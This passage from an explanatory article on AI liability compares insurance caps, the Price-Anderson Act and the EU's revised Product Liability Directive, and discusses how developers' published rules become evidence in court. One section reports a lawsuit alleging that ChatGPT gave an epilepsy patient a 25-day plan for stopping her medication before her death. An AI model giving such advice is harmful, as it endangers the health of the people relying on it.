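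Insurers also limit how much they will pay. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster insurers have ever covered, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, and the catastrophe in Weil's example would cost ten times as much.

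The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor's operator must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification and document their safety work.

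Weil considers the act a poor model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses. That may be tolerable for reactors, which engineers know how to make safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of very capable AI. An AI pool would also be much smaller. If five developers each promised $2 billion, the pool would total $10 billion. Each developer would have a reason to worry about the safety of the others' models, but competitors are unlikely to let each other inspect them.

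Compulsory insurance is most useful for harms that would bankrupt a small developer but not its insurer, such as the $2 billion accident in the earlier example. It cannot cover a $1 trillion loss. For risks of that size, only rules that prevent the deployment are likely to help, because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.

### Europe's combination

The European Union has linked its safety rules to its liability rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and expressly treats software as a product, even if customers only use it online. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a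 developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is only information.

Suppose the Sacramento deaths had happened in Lyon in 2027, with a model released that year. The families would first have to show that their claim was plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. After that, the directive could help them in several ways:

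- If the developer did not hand over the evidence, the court would presume that the product was defective.
- If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court would also presume a defect.
- If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the families showed they were likely.

The developer could rebut each presumption. It would also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though national law can remove this defence.

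The second presumption makes safety regulation more useful to victims, because a regulator's finding of a breach can help them win their cases. It probably would not apply to a developer that merely filed an incident report late, since a late report does not make a product unsafe. It also would not apply to a breach of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers. Europe therefore has the same weakness as California if its binding rules are too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

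The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property and data. It would not compensate a company such as Hugging Face, or a person denied a loan by a biased system. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped more of these victims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those victims now have to rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

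### When reports become evidence

American plaintiffs already use developers' published documents against them. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. Her parents' complaint cites OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models' behavior, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Users cannot override the rulebook's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit in October.

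No law required OpenAI to publish that level of detail, and the suit gives other developers a reason to publish less. Fear of creating evidence may also stop a company from investigating its own risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators could require such investigations or have courts count them in the developer's favour.

Strict liability is another possible remedy, since a plaintiff would no longer need records of carelessness to win. But the punitive damages Weil proposes could again discourage developers from keeping records, because plaintiffs seeking those damages would need evidence such as an engineer's written estimate that a model had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

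Compulsory reporting has an advantage over voluntary disclosure because a developer cannot lawfully protect itself by writing nothing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that alone does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. A family could ask for that copy once it had sued over an accident, but it would have no reason to sue the company if it did not know AI was involved, and the state's anonymized yearly summary would be unlikely to reveal this to the family.
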